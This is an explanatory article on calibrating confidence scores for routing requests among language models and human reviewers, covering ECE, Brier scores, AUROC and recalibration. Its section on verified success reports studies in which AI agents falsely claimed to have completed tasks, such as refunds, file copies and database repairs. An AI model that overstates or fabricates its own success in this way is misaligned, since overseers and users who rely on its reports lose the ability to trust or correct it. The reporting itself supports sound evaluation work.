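# Calibration of Model Confidence for Routing Decisions

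## Routers, confidence scores and verified success

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, differ a lot in price and ability, and many organisations use several of them. A router decides which model, agent or person handles a task, or whether to accept an answer that a model has already produced. Easy requests rarely need the most expensive model, so a router that can tell easy requests from hard ones saves money and time with little loss of quality. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the field and sorts routing methods by when the router decides, what information it uses and how it computes the decision.

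Many routers decide using a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that the operator reads as the probability that the chosen route will succeed. That reading is correct only if the score is calibrated. For example, about 80 percent of tasks scored 0.8 should succeed. Checking calibration requires first establishing where the score comes from, which event's probability it is meant to estimate, and what counts as success.

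Suppose a customer tells an online shop that their $80 lamp arrived broken and asks for a full refund. A small, cheap model could handle the request. It works as an agent, so it can look up orders, call the payment system and write replies. A larger model would cost twenty times as much per request, and an employee would cost even more.

### Three places to put the decision

The shop can choose a model before any answer exists. The router can then use only the text of the request and whatever the shop knows about each model's price and record. Some of these routers look up similar past requests and compare how each model did on them. Moslem and Kelleher also describe RouteLLM, which learned from human votes on pairs of chatbot answers to estimate how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's. Only one model runs for each request, which keeps the design cheap and fast, but if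 the small model looks up the wrong order, nothing in the design catches the mistake.

In a cascade, the small model answers the lamp request first, a check scores the answer, and the larger model gets the request only if the score falls below a threshold. FrugalGPT, an early example in the same survey, works through a fixed list of models this way. At each step, a small scoring model reads the request and the answer. The shop now pays for the small model on every request and for both models whenever it escalates. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a one-step router can pick from a broad pool of models but can't revise its choice, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but can't freely choose the next model. Some hybrids pick the best next model at every step.

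The third design is a gate that sends doubtful answers to a person. It works like a cascade, but human reviewers are slow and limited in number, so the operator often sets a review budget first and then flags the answers with the worst scores. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such a gate on simulated customer-service work. A small text classifier flagged the 10 percent of conversations most likely to contain a false claim of completion. The flagged set held 72 percent of all such claims, and half of the flags were false alarms. A gate also covers requests that no model in the pool can handle, where a bigger model would only add expense.

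Real systems mix these designs. Moslem and Kelleher suggest treating a router as a pipeline that makes a first choice of model using little compute, checks the answer, and then decides whether to accept, refine or escalate it. They also stress that a router's mistakes differ in severity. Sending an easy request to the large model wastes some money and a few seconds, whereas leaving a hard request with the small one may give the customer a wrong answer.

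### Where the confidence number comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each candidate token before picking one. Averaging those probabilities over the answer gives a confidence score with little extra computation. The average depends on the answer's wording as well as its content, and it can stay near its maximum even when the answer is wrong. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested seven pairings of small and larger models on five question sets. In 32 of the 35 combinations, the small model's token-level uncertainty was practically zero whether it was right or wrong. One model answered "D" with no measurable uncertainty when the correct answer was B, and five fresh attempts at the same question gave D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal used at most 50 questions per combination, and many of the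 answers were a single letter or word, so the effect may be weaker for longer answers.

A variant asks the model whether the answer it just gave is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true".

The operator can also ask the model for a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer, asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, and divides the reply by 100. This method can be used with any model that accepts text, but small models' scores vary too little for a router to sort requests by them. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) give a near-maximum score more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

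Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem by relying on the model's behaviour. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and calculates the share of samples that match the answer being scored. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as a typical number. Semantic entropy refines this method by first grouping the samples by meaning, so that "eighty dollars" and "$80" count as the same answer, and then measuring how widely they spread. Both methods miss errors that a model makes every time. One of Mudgal's small models repeated its mistakes in this way, and its requests almost never reached the larger model that could have helped.

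Sampling is also expensive because it runs on every request, including those the router doesn't escalate. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) calculates the break-even point. With ten samples per request and one request in ten escalated, the cascade costs less than sending everything to the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than eleven times as much as a small-model answer. If the cascade escalates three in ten, the ratio has to exceed fourteen. At the shop's ratio of twenty, ten samples would save money, but twenty would not, even at the lower escalation rate. The lamp request is harder to sample than a quiz question because the shop can't let an agent issue the refund ten times to see whether the attempts agree. The samples have to stop at a plan or run against a copy of the payment system.

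A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through its layers) to predict whether the answer is right. It learns from past answers already marked right or wrong. In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight scoring methods on eight small models and fourteen datasets. Probes and a token-probability measure called perplexity were the most useful for routing, while the confidence percentages that models stated were consistently poor. The models date from 2024, so the ranking may not carry over to current ones. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) retrained the small model on its own answers, each followed by a special marker. The marker was "confident" if the answer had been correct and "unconfident" if not. The score is the relative probability of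 the "confident" marker.

The last source is a separate judging model, which reads the request, the answer and perhaps a log of the agent's actions, then returns a verdict with a confidence score. It doesn't need access to the first model's internals. Advani measured about four seconds per judge call and about a millisecond for the small text classifier.

| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra cost per request | Marked examples needed to build it |
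|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's token probabilities | None; one short call for the true-or-false variant | No |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | No |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, and freedom to rerun the task | Often 5 to 20 further answers | No |
| Trained probe | The model's internal states | Very small | Yes |
| Judging model | The request and the answer as text | One further model call | Only if the judge is a trained scorer |

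Most of these methods need an answer to work on, so a router that chooses before any model has run can't use them. A probe is a partial exception, since it can read the small model's internal state once the model has processed the request. All five methods can produce numbers between 0 and 1, but those numbers aren't trustworthy as probabilities until someone has compared them with outcomes.

### What the number is a probability of

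Say the lamp request gets a score of 0.3. A 30 percent chance of what?

A confidence score could estimate the chance that the small model's answer is right, the chance that the large model's answer would be right, or the chance that escalating would help because the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Pishehvar and colleagues treat these as separate targets and show how they diverge as requests get harder. Both models handle an easy request, so escalation gains nothing. On a request of medium difficulty, the small model fails and the large one succeeds, so escalation helps. On a very hard request, both fail and escalation is useless again. For example, if a customer's order is missing from a shop's database, a score of 0.05 for the small model may be perfectly calibrated, but the request should still go to a person rather than a bigger model. Escalating can also do harm, when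 the small model is right and the large one is wrong.

The three designs need to predict different events. A gate in front of a person mostly needs the probability of the first event. A router that chooses in advance needs a success probability for each model it might pick. A cascade would ideally use the probability of the third event, but its score usually comes from the small model alone and carries no direct information about the large one. Such a score can predict the benefit of escalation only to the extent that the same requests are hard for both models. RouteLLM instead outputs the probability that one answer beats another in a comparison, and the winning answer can still be wrong.

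A score has to be checked against outcomes of the event it is meant to predict. If that event is "the small model is right", an operator needs only the small model's results. Checking a score for "escalating would help" requires both models' results on the same requests. An ordinary log doesn't contain these, because the large model never ran on the requests that stayed with the small one, so the operator would have to run both models on a sample and pay for the duplicate runs.

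### What counts as verified success

All of this requires a record of which tasks succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the lamp example, the outcome is a processed refund of the right amount to the right customer. Verified success is an outcome that passes a check independent of the confidence score, such as a comparison with a reference answer, a test run or an inspection of the resulting state.

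The agent's own report is the easiest label to obtain, but it is a poor one. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, agents ended 45 and 48 percent of their failed runs, respectively, by claiming an action that the records showed had not happened. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming work against logs of the agents' actions and found that 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Such a claim doesn't prove that the task failed, since an agent can finish the job and misdescribe it. But in a separate set of cases where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down, overstated success was by far the most common fault.

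Using a second model to check claims of completion was unreliable in two studies. Advani tried five judging models from 2024 and 2025 with several prompts and found them barely better than chance at telling false claims from real ones, apparently because they took confident closing language as evidence. A newer judge made the opposite error in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), which tested agents built on seven models. Each agent had to copy a file to a named storage site and confirm that it had arrived. An independent program polled the site every three seconds for thirty seconds, and its record was the reference. The table applies five possible labels to the same 56 runs.

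| Who or what decides that the run succeeded | Runs counted as successes | Failures among them | Real successes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 45 | 21 | 9 |
| Absence of error or health alarms | 46 | 14 | 1 |
| A judging model reading the transcript | 13 | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the site when the agent reports | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| The site watched until the deadline (the reference) | 33 | 0 | 0 |

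The result of a calibration check depends on which success labels it uses. If a router had given every one of these runs a confidence of 0.8, the score would look perfectly calibrated against the agents' own reports, which put the success rate at 80 percent. It would look far too high against the judge's labels, which put the rate at 23 percent. The actual rate was 59 percent. When the judge also supplies the confidence score, the check compares the judge with itself and misses any mistake that the score and the label share.

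Executed checks can also give wrong results, for example because of when they run. The single look at the site did almost as well as the full watch when the job was to copy a file, but when the job was to delete a file everywhere, it wrongly passed 9 of 16 failures. *Incident-Arena* (2026) includes a harsher case, in which an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved after a test write succeeded between breakages. All 11 runs failed the checks on the final outcome.

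A check also tests only the conditions its author wrote into it. The check used by Orzechowski and colleagues compared the size of the copied file but not its contents. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which served the customer better than the expected solution. For qualities such as the tone of a reply, the best available label is a qualified person's judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. A reference answer or an executed check is still the stronger label wherever one exists, because its author can set the condition before the run and nothing the agent writes afterwards changes the result.

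## The measures, worked through on a log of 200 routing decisions

Suppose the online shop tests its small model on 200 customer requests, using a copy of the payment system so that mistakes do no harm. For each request, the shop records the confidence score, then checks the resulting state to see whether the model did what the customer needed. The small model finishes every request, including those a live router would have escalated, so that the shop can learn how often low-confidence requests succeed. The numbers in this log are invented, and the score takes only five values to keep the arithmetic short.

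| Confidence | Decisions | Verified successes | Failures | Observed success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Mean 0.76 | 200 | 136 | 64 | 0.68 | +0.08 |

The base rate, the share of all decisions that end in verified success, is 136 out of 200, or 0.68. Mean confidence is 0.76, so the score is 0.08 too high on average.

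All the usual measures need only two entries per decision, the confidence and whether the task succeeded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks already supply both. Yet in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found dozens of benchmark results and no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing figure as a flaw in method. They concede that researchers still lack agreed definitions of both confidence and correctness for open-ended writing. The shop would need its own log even if every developer published a figure, because a score calibrated on exam questions may not be calibrated on refunds.

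The scores in a log should also come from the same point in each run. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it starts reasoning, which can only estimate how often it would solve the request, from its confidence once it has an answer, which can estimate whether that answer is right. The shop takes all its scores after the model has answered.

### The calibration curve

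A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The shop's curve rises too slowly, with the success rate climbing only from 0.40 to 0.80 as confidence climbs from 0.25 to 0.95. The curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it near 0.58 and ends well below it. Higher confidence always goes with more success, so the score is informative, but it is too low at the low end and too high at the high end.

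Meteorologists made this comparison long before machine learning researchers did. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecast probability of rain was 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster had some skill but should adjust the probability scale.

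*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of diagram to show that a deep image classifier was badly overconfident, although a smaller network of an older design was well calibrated. Language models are often overconfident too. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found all nine overconfident.

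Guo and colleagues note that the curve doesn't show how many decisions each point represents. In the shop's log, the top point represents 80 decisions and the bottom one 20, so a useful chart also includes the counts.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of decisions:

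ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |rₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the total number of decisions, nₖ is the number in group k, pₖ is the group's confidence and rₖ is its observed success rate. For the shop:

ECE = (80 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.15) / 200 = 26 / 200 = 0.13

The stated confidence is off by 13 points on average, as measured by ECE. That is more than the 8-point difference between mean confidence and the base rate, because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. In the 8-point difference, underconfidence at the bottom of the scale offsets part of the overconfidence at the top.

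Most real scores vary continuously, so few decisions share a value. The analyst therefore sorts the decisions into bins and uses the mean confidence in each bin as pₖ. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE in this form, with ten bins, in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They also defined maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the shop's log. Later researchers usually cite the same team's 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, for both measures. Guo and colleagues then used ECE as their main measure, with fifteen bins.

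The nine models in the study by Ozaki and colleagues had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.42, so the shop's router would be among the better calibrated.

### The Brier score

The Brier score works on single decisions, with no groups or bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. At confidence 0.95, a success adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors and a failure adds 0.9025, 361 times as much. The five groups in the shop's table add, in order, 14.6, 11.625, 7.275, 5.15 and 5.25. The total is 43.9, and dividing it by the 200 decisions gives a score of 0.2195. The 16 failures at confidence 0.95 account for about a third of the total.

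Brier wanted a score that a forecaster couldn't game. Under the scoring systems of the day, the forecast that earned the best marks was often different from what the forecaster believed, and some forecasters hedged accordingly. Squared error removes that temptation. Suppose a task's true probability of success is q and the router reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

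= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Changing p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The router therefore minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference |p − y| lacks the property because exaggerating can lower the expected error. If q is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while reporting 1 gives 0.20.

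Brier's original score ran from 0 to 2 because it added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". In the 1950 paper's example of ten forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. On today's 0-to-1 scale, those scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.

The older scale is still in use, and it isn't always obvious which scale a paper uses. Ozaki and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.896 for Nemotron, which answered 51 percent of the questions correctly. On the 0-to-1 scale, a model with that accuracy would score only 0.49 even if it were completely certain of every answer. Their scores almost certainly add up the errors over all the answer options, so comparing them with the shop's 0.2195 would be misleading.

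### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

It's hard to tell whether 0.2195 is good without knowing how predictable the tasks were. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that separate the router's contribution from the difficulty of the tasks. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the formulas:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

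| Part | Formula (b is the base rate) | Value in the shop's log |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (rₖ − pₖ)² | 0.01825 |
| Resolution | Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (rₖ − b)² | 0.01635 |
| Uncertainty | b × (1 − b) | 0.2176 |

The sum is 0.01825 − 0.01635 + 0.2176 = 0.2195, as before.

Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE. Despite the name, lower is better, and perfectly calibrated confidence scores have a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate, and it's the only part that improves the score. Nearly half of the shop's resolution comes from the 20 decisions at confidence 0.25, which succeed 28 points less often than average. The 50 decisions at 0.85 contribute almost nothing, because their success rate of 0.70 is close to the base rate of 0.68. Uncertainty depends only on how often the small model succeeds, so changing the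 confidence scores doesn't affect it.

Siegert derives the same three numbers in a way that is easier to interpret. Score three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes:

- The router's actual confidences score 0.2195.
- The same five groups, each relabelled with its observed success rate, score 0.20125.
- A constant forecast of 0.68 scores 0.2176.

Reliability is how much the relabelling lowers the score, 0.2195 − 0.20125. Resolution is how much lower the relabelled forecast scores than the constant one, 0.2176 − 0.20125. The shop could hope to bring its score down to about 0.201 by correcting the numbers alone. It should expect a slightly smaller improvement on new requests, since the relabelling is scored on the same outcomes used to produce it.

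In the same comparison, the shop's router does slightly worse than a router that gives every request a confidence of 0.68. Its inaccurate confidence values hurt its score slightly more than its sorting of requests helps. The constant router has an ECE of exactly zero, but it is useless for routing because it gives every request the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this loophole in ECE, as do Finlay and colleagues, and some real confidence scores come close to this case.

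An experiment by Ozaki and colleagues shows how misleading a falling ECE can be. They identified phrases in the models' reasoning that went with high confidence, then told the models to avoid them. For a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy also fell from 62 to 25 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve, and the Brier score rose from 0.615 to 0.769. Several of the other models kept their accuracy, but this one is an exception to the paper's overall conclusion that the method improves calibration without hurting performance.

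The uncertainty part makes Brier scores hard to compare across models or task sets. In the same study, Llama 3.3 had the lowest ECE of the nine models before any intervention, but its Brier score of 0.685 was much worse than Phi-4's 0.405. Llama 3.3 answered 38 percent of the questions correctly and Phi-4 answered 80 percent, which probably explains much of the difference.

Siegert warns that the base rate can be too easy a benchmark. If the small model succeeds on 90 percent of refunds and 50 percent of address changes, the shop could route by request type without a confidence score, so a new score should have to outperform that rule. Siegert also warns that after a continuous score is binned, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because replacing each confidence with its bin's average creates a slightly different forecast.

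### False confidence and false uncertainty

An operator often cares less about averages than about the mistakes of trusting a decision that fails and doubting one that succeeds. Counting these mistakes requires cut-offs, so suppose the shop calls a decision confident if its confidence score is 0.8 or above and doubtful if the score is below 0.5.

| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
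| Confident (0.8 or above) | 99 | 31 | 130 |
| In between | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Doubtful (below 0.5) | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| All decisions | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The false-confidence rate is the share of verified failures that had high confidence. In this log, it is 31 of 64, or 48 percent. The false-uncertainty rate is the share of verified successes that had low confidence, which is 19 of 136, or 14 percent.

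The same 31 and 19 decisions give very different percentages with a different denominator. Of the 130 confident decisions, 31 (24 percent) failed, and of the 40 doubtful decisions, 19 (48 percent) succeeded.

Which denominator to use depends on who is asking. A manager who wants to know what share of the small model's failures would get past a review of everything below 0.8 needs the 31 of 64. An employee deciding whether to trust one confident reply needs the 31 of 130. For false uncertainty, the 19 of 136 is the share of good work that the shop would escalate unnecessarily if it escalated only doubtful requests. The reviewer who receives those requests will notice the 19 of 40, since almost half of them already had good answers.

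The two kinds of rate also respond differently to a change in the mix of requests. Say the shop adds 200 very easy requests, and the small model completes them all with a confidence of 0.95. The false-confidence rate stays at 31 of 64, but the share of confident decisions that fail drops from 24 percent to about 9 percent (31 of 330), even though the router is no better at spotting failures.

The cut-off matters just as much. If "confident" means 0.9 or above, only 16 of the 64 failures count as confident, and the false-confidence rate falls from 48 to 25 percent without any change to the router. A report that gives only a "false-confidence rate of 25 percent" could describe many different routers. It needs to state the cut-off and the denominator, preferably with the raw counts, because a rate based on 40 decisions has a wide margin of error.

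Some false confidence is unavoidable. If the shop's scores were perfectly calibrated, 5 percent of the 80 decisions at 0.95 and 15 percent of the 50 decisions at 0.85 would still fail, for an expected total of 11.5. The log has 31 such failures, and miscalibration explains the excess of about 20.

### Ranking successes above failures

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank successes above failures, and the usual measure is AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

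The shop's log has 136 × 64 = 8,704 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 4,737 of them, the two tie in 1,960, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2,007. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is (4,737 + 980) / 8,704, or about 0.66. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, so the shop's score is useful but weak.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted as the operator lowers the threshold for accepting an answer. At a threshold of 0.95, the shop accepts 47 percent of the successes and 25 percent of the failures. At 0.85, it accepts 73 percent of the successes and 48 percent of the failures. With a better score, the shop can accept more of the successes for the same share of failures.

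A model can do well on one of AUROC and ECE and poorly on the other. The constant router has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5. In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, a classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.14. It separated the two classes almost perfectly, but the probabilities it assigned were wrong.

For routing, weak discrimination, which AUROC measures, is usually a more serious problem than poor calibration. A router's operator can choose a threshold from logged outcomes and correct inflated confidences later, but if the score ranks failures above successes, no threshold will separate them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model could overstate every confidence by 10 points without changing its AUROC. Their point is fair when people read the number and act on it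 directly.

### How far to trust an ECE

The shop's ECE of 0.13 depends partly on how the analyst groups the decisions into bins. Ten equal-width bins put each of the five confidence values in its own bin and give 0.13. Three equal-width bins give 0.115, and a single bin gives 0.08. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the calculation amounts to fitting a histogram to the success rates, so the number and placement of the bins affect the result.

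The three-bin result is lower because errors cancel. The decisions at 0.45 and 0.65 now share the middle bin. The score is 10 points too low for the 20 decisions at 0.45 and 5 points too high for the 30 at 0.65, but the bin looks almost perfect because its mean confidence is 0.57 and its success rate is 0.58. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), such cancellation makes it hard to know whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or just errors that happen to offset each other.

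Pooling different kinds of task can hide errors in the same way. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, calculates calibration separately for each held-out set of images and then averages the results. The share of cancers differs between the sets, and pooling them would let overestimates in one offset underestimates in another. Suppose the shop's score is 0.8 for every request in a batch of refunds and an equal number of address changes. If all the refunds succeed but only 60 percent of the address changes do, the overall success rate is 80 percent, which matches the score. Finer bins wouldn't reveal the problem because the scores are identical, so the shop would have to check each type of request separately.

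Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer decisions in each bin, so chance affects each bin's success rate more. Even if the shop's score were perfectly calibrated, the success rate in a group of 20 decisions would rarely match the stated confidence exactly. ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel. With the shop's five groups, a perfectly calibrated score would still have an average ECE of about 0.045. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves more generally that a sample's ECE overestimates, on average, the calibration error of the binned score.

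Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each from a perfectly calibrated model and calculated ECE with fifteen equal-width bins. ECE was consistently large, even though the true calibration error was zero. Across their simulations, the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones that should score best.

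With unlimited data, binning can only hide errors, so it tends to make ECE too low. In a finite sample, ECE can be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grows with the sample. Roelofs and colleagues recommend giving each bin the same number of decisions rather than the same width. They also propose adding bins as long as the observed success rate keeps rising from one bin to the next. They tested their version against standard ECE on ten image classifiers, using each to choose among three recalibration methods. Standard ECE picked the same method as a more careful estimate in three cases, and their version did so in seven.

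Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, for continuous scores, no method can estimate a squared version of ECE accurately for every possible pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. If no two decisions share a score, the true success rate could jump up and down between neighbouring scores, and the sample wouldn't show it. This result doesn't apply to the shop's log because its score takes only five values, so the success rate at each value settles as the log grows.

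Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, needs no bins. The analyst sorts the decisions by confidence and subtracts the confidence from the outcome of each one. The analyst then multiplies each difference by the next, adds up the products and divides by the number of decisions. Where a score is too high, neighbouring differences both tend to be negative, so their products are positive on average. For a calibrated score, the differences are noise and the products average zero. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. It can fall far short only if the success rate rises and falls many times along the confidence scale, which is unlikely for most real scores.

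### Three ways to correct the numbers

Recalibration means fitting a map from raw scores to observed success rates on labelled data. All three common methods change only the score the router uses, not the underlying model.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits a logistic regression. For a score that is already a probability, the analyst first converts it to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The new confidence is

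p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + c)

where σ turns log odds back into a probability. The analyst chooses a and c to make the logged outcomes as likely as possible. On the shop's log, a is about 0.42 and c about 0.15. Confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25 become roughly 0.80, 0.71, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.42. ECE on the same log falls from 0.13 to below 0.01, and the Brier score falls to 0.201, now better than the constant router's.

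If the slope a is below 1, the raw scores are too extreme, which fits the flat calibration curve. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports this slope alongside ECE because the slope doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no score, it divides the log odds by T, so p′ = σ(logit(p) / T). The best value for the shop is about 2.1, which pulls every score towards 0.5. No score can cross 0.5, so the 0.45 group, which moves up to 0.48, can't reach its actual success rate of 0.55. Guo and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks that choose among many classes, where it divides the raw output for every class by T. It worked better than more elaborate methods on most of their image datasets. In one case it cut ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

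Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate doesn't fall as confidence rises. It fits the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error. The shop's observed rates already rise from group to group, so the method replaces each confidence with its group's success rate. If the 0.45 group had succeeded 13 times out of 20, its rate of 0.65 would have been higher than the 0.60 of the group above it. Isotonic regression would have merged the two groups and given both their joint rate, 31 of 50, or 0.62.

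Choosing between them means weighing flexibility against the amount of data available. In the simulation by Naeini and colleagues with the near-perfect classifier, Platt scaling left ECE at 0.15 because the error didn't have the shape of a logistic curve, whereas isotonic regression brought ECE to zero. But a flexible method can fit chance patterns in a small log. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) tests a method that combines scaling with binning. With 1,000 labelled examples and 100 bins on ImageNet images, the method's calibration error was nearly five times lower than that of histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the bin's success rate. Whichever method the shop uses, it should fit the map on one part of its log and calculate ECE and the Brier score on another.

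None of these methods makes the score much better at separating successes from failures. Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score are both strictly increasing, so they keep the scores in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring groups into ties, which may change AUROC a little. With several answer options, temperature scaling never changes the model's answer, but it can change which of two questions has the higher top probability, because the top probability also depends on the scores of the other options.

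Recalibration does change the meaning of a threshold. Suppose the shop lets the small model act alone only when its estimated chance of success is at least 75 percent. With the raw scores, this rule accepts 130 requests, including the 50 at 0.85, which succeed only 70 percent of the time. After Platt scaling, it accepts only the 80 requests whose raw score was 0.95. The shop could have accepted the same 80 by setting a threshold of 0.9 on the raw score, but it would have needed the log to choose that threshold.

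## Eight confidence scores used to decide which answers skip human review

An operator deciding which answers can skip human review often starts from a tolerable error rate. If up to 5 percent of the unreviewed answers may be wrong, the operator looks for the lowest threshold at which at least 95 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The share of answers accepted at that threshold is the coverage at 95 percent accuracy. In the shop's log of 200 requests, coverage at 80 percent accuracy is 40 percent, because only the 80 requests scored 0.95 succeed that often. Coverage at 90 percent accuracy is zero because no group of requests in the log succeeds that often, and recalibrating the scores wouldn't create one.

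*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) measures the coverage of eight confidence scores on one model's answers, meaning the share of answers that can skip human review. The score with the highest coverage at high accuracy had an expected calibration error (ECE) three times that of the best-calibrated scores, which let almost no answers skip review.

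### One small model and eight scores

Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 validation questions. All but 164 came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, where the model has no passage and chooses among options that include common misconceptions.

A program graded the answers. A SQuAD answer passes if it contains a reference answer word for word and isn't much longer than it, so copying the whole passage doesn't pass. Otherwise the program calculates F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the answer, and passes anything at 0.8 or above. If the reference is "4 July 1776", then "July 1776" scores 0.8 and passes, while "1776" scores 0.5 and fails. A TruthfulQA answer passes if the option it most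 resembles is correct. Under these rules, Gemma got 81 percent of the questions right.

Four of the scores needed no training:

- Stated confidence is a probability that Gemma writes alongside its own answer.
- The judge score comes from a separate call in which the same Gemma model reads the question and the answer, writes a short reason and then gives a probability.
- Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It has an AUROC of 0.80, but averaging over the model's whole output, which also includes formatting and an explanatory sentence, lowers that to 0.64.
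- Laya is a separate open model that answers the question "Is the answer given correct?" with a probability and writes no text.

Alves and Vermeersch trained the other four on Gemma's graded answers to about 88,000 other questions, some of which they held back for tuning. Three are text classifiers that work from numerical summaries of the passage, question and answer. They don't need the model's internals, so they also work with models available only through a web service.

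The last score comes from a linear probe. After Gemma finishes its answer, the probe takes the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token, the only position that can draw on the passage, the question and the complete answer. The probe standardizes each number, multiplies it by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. It has 2,305 parameters, and training it does not change Gemma. Fitting the probe took less than two minutes once Gemma's internal states had been saved.

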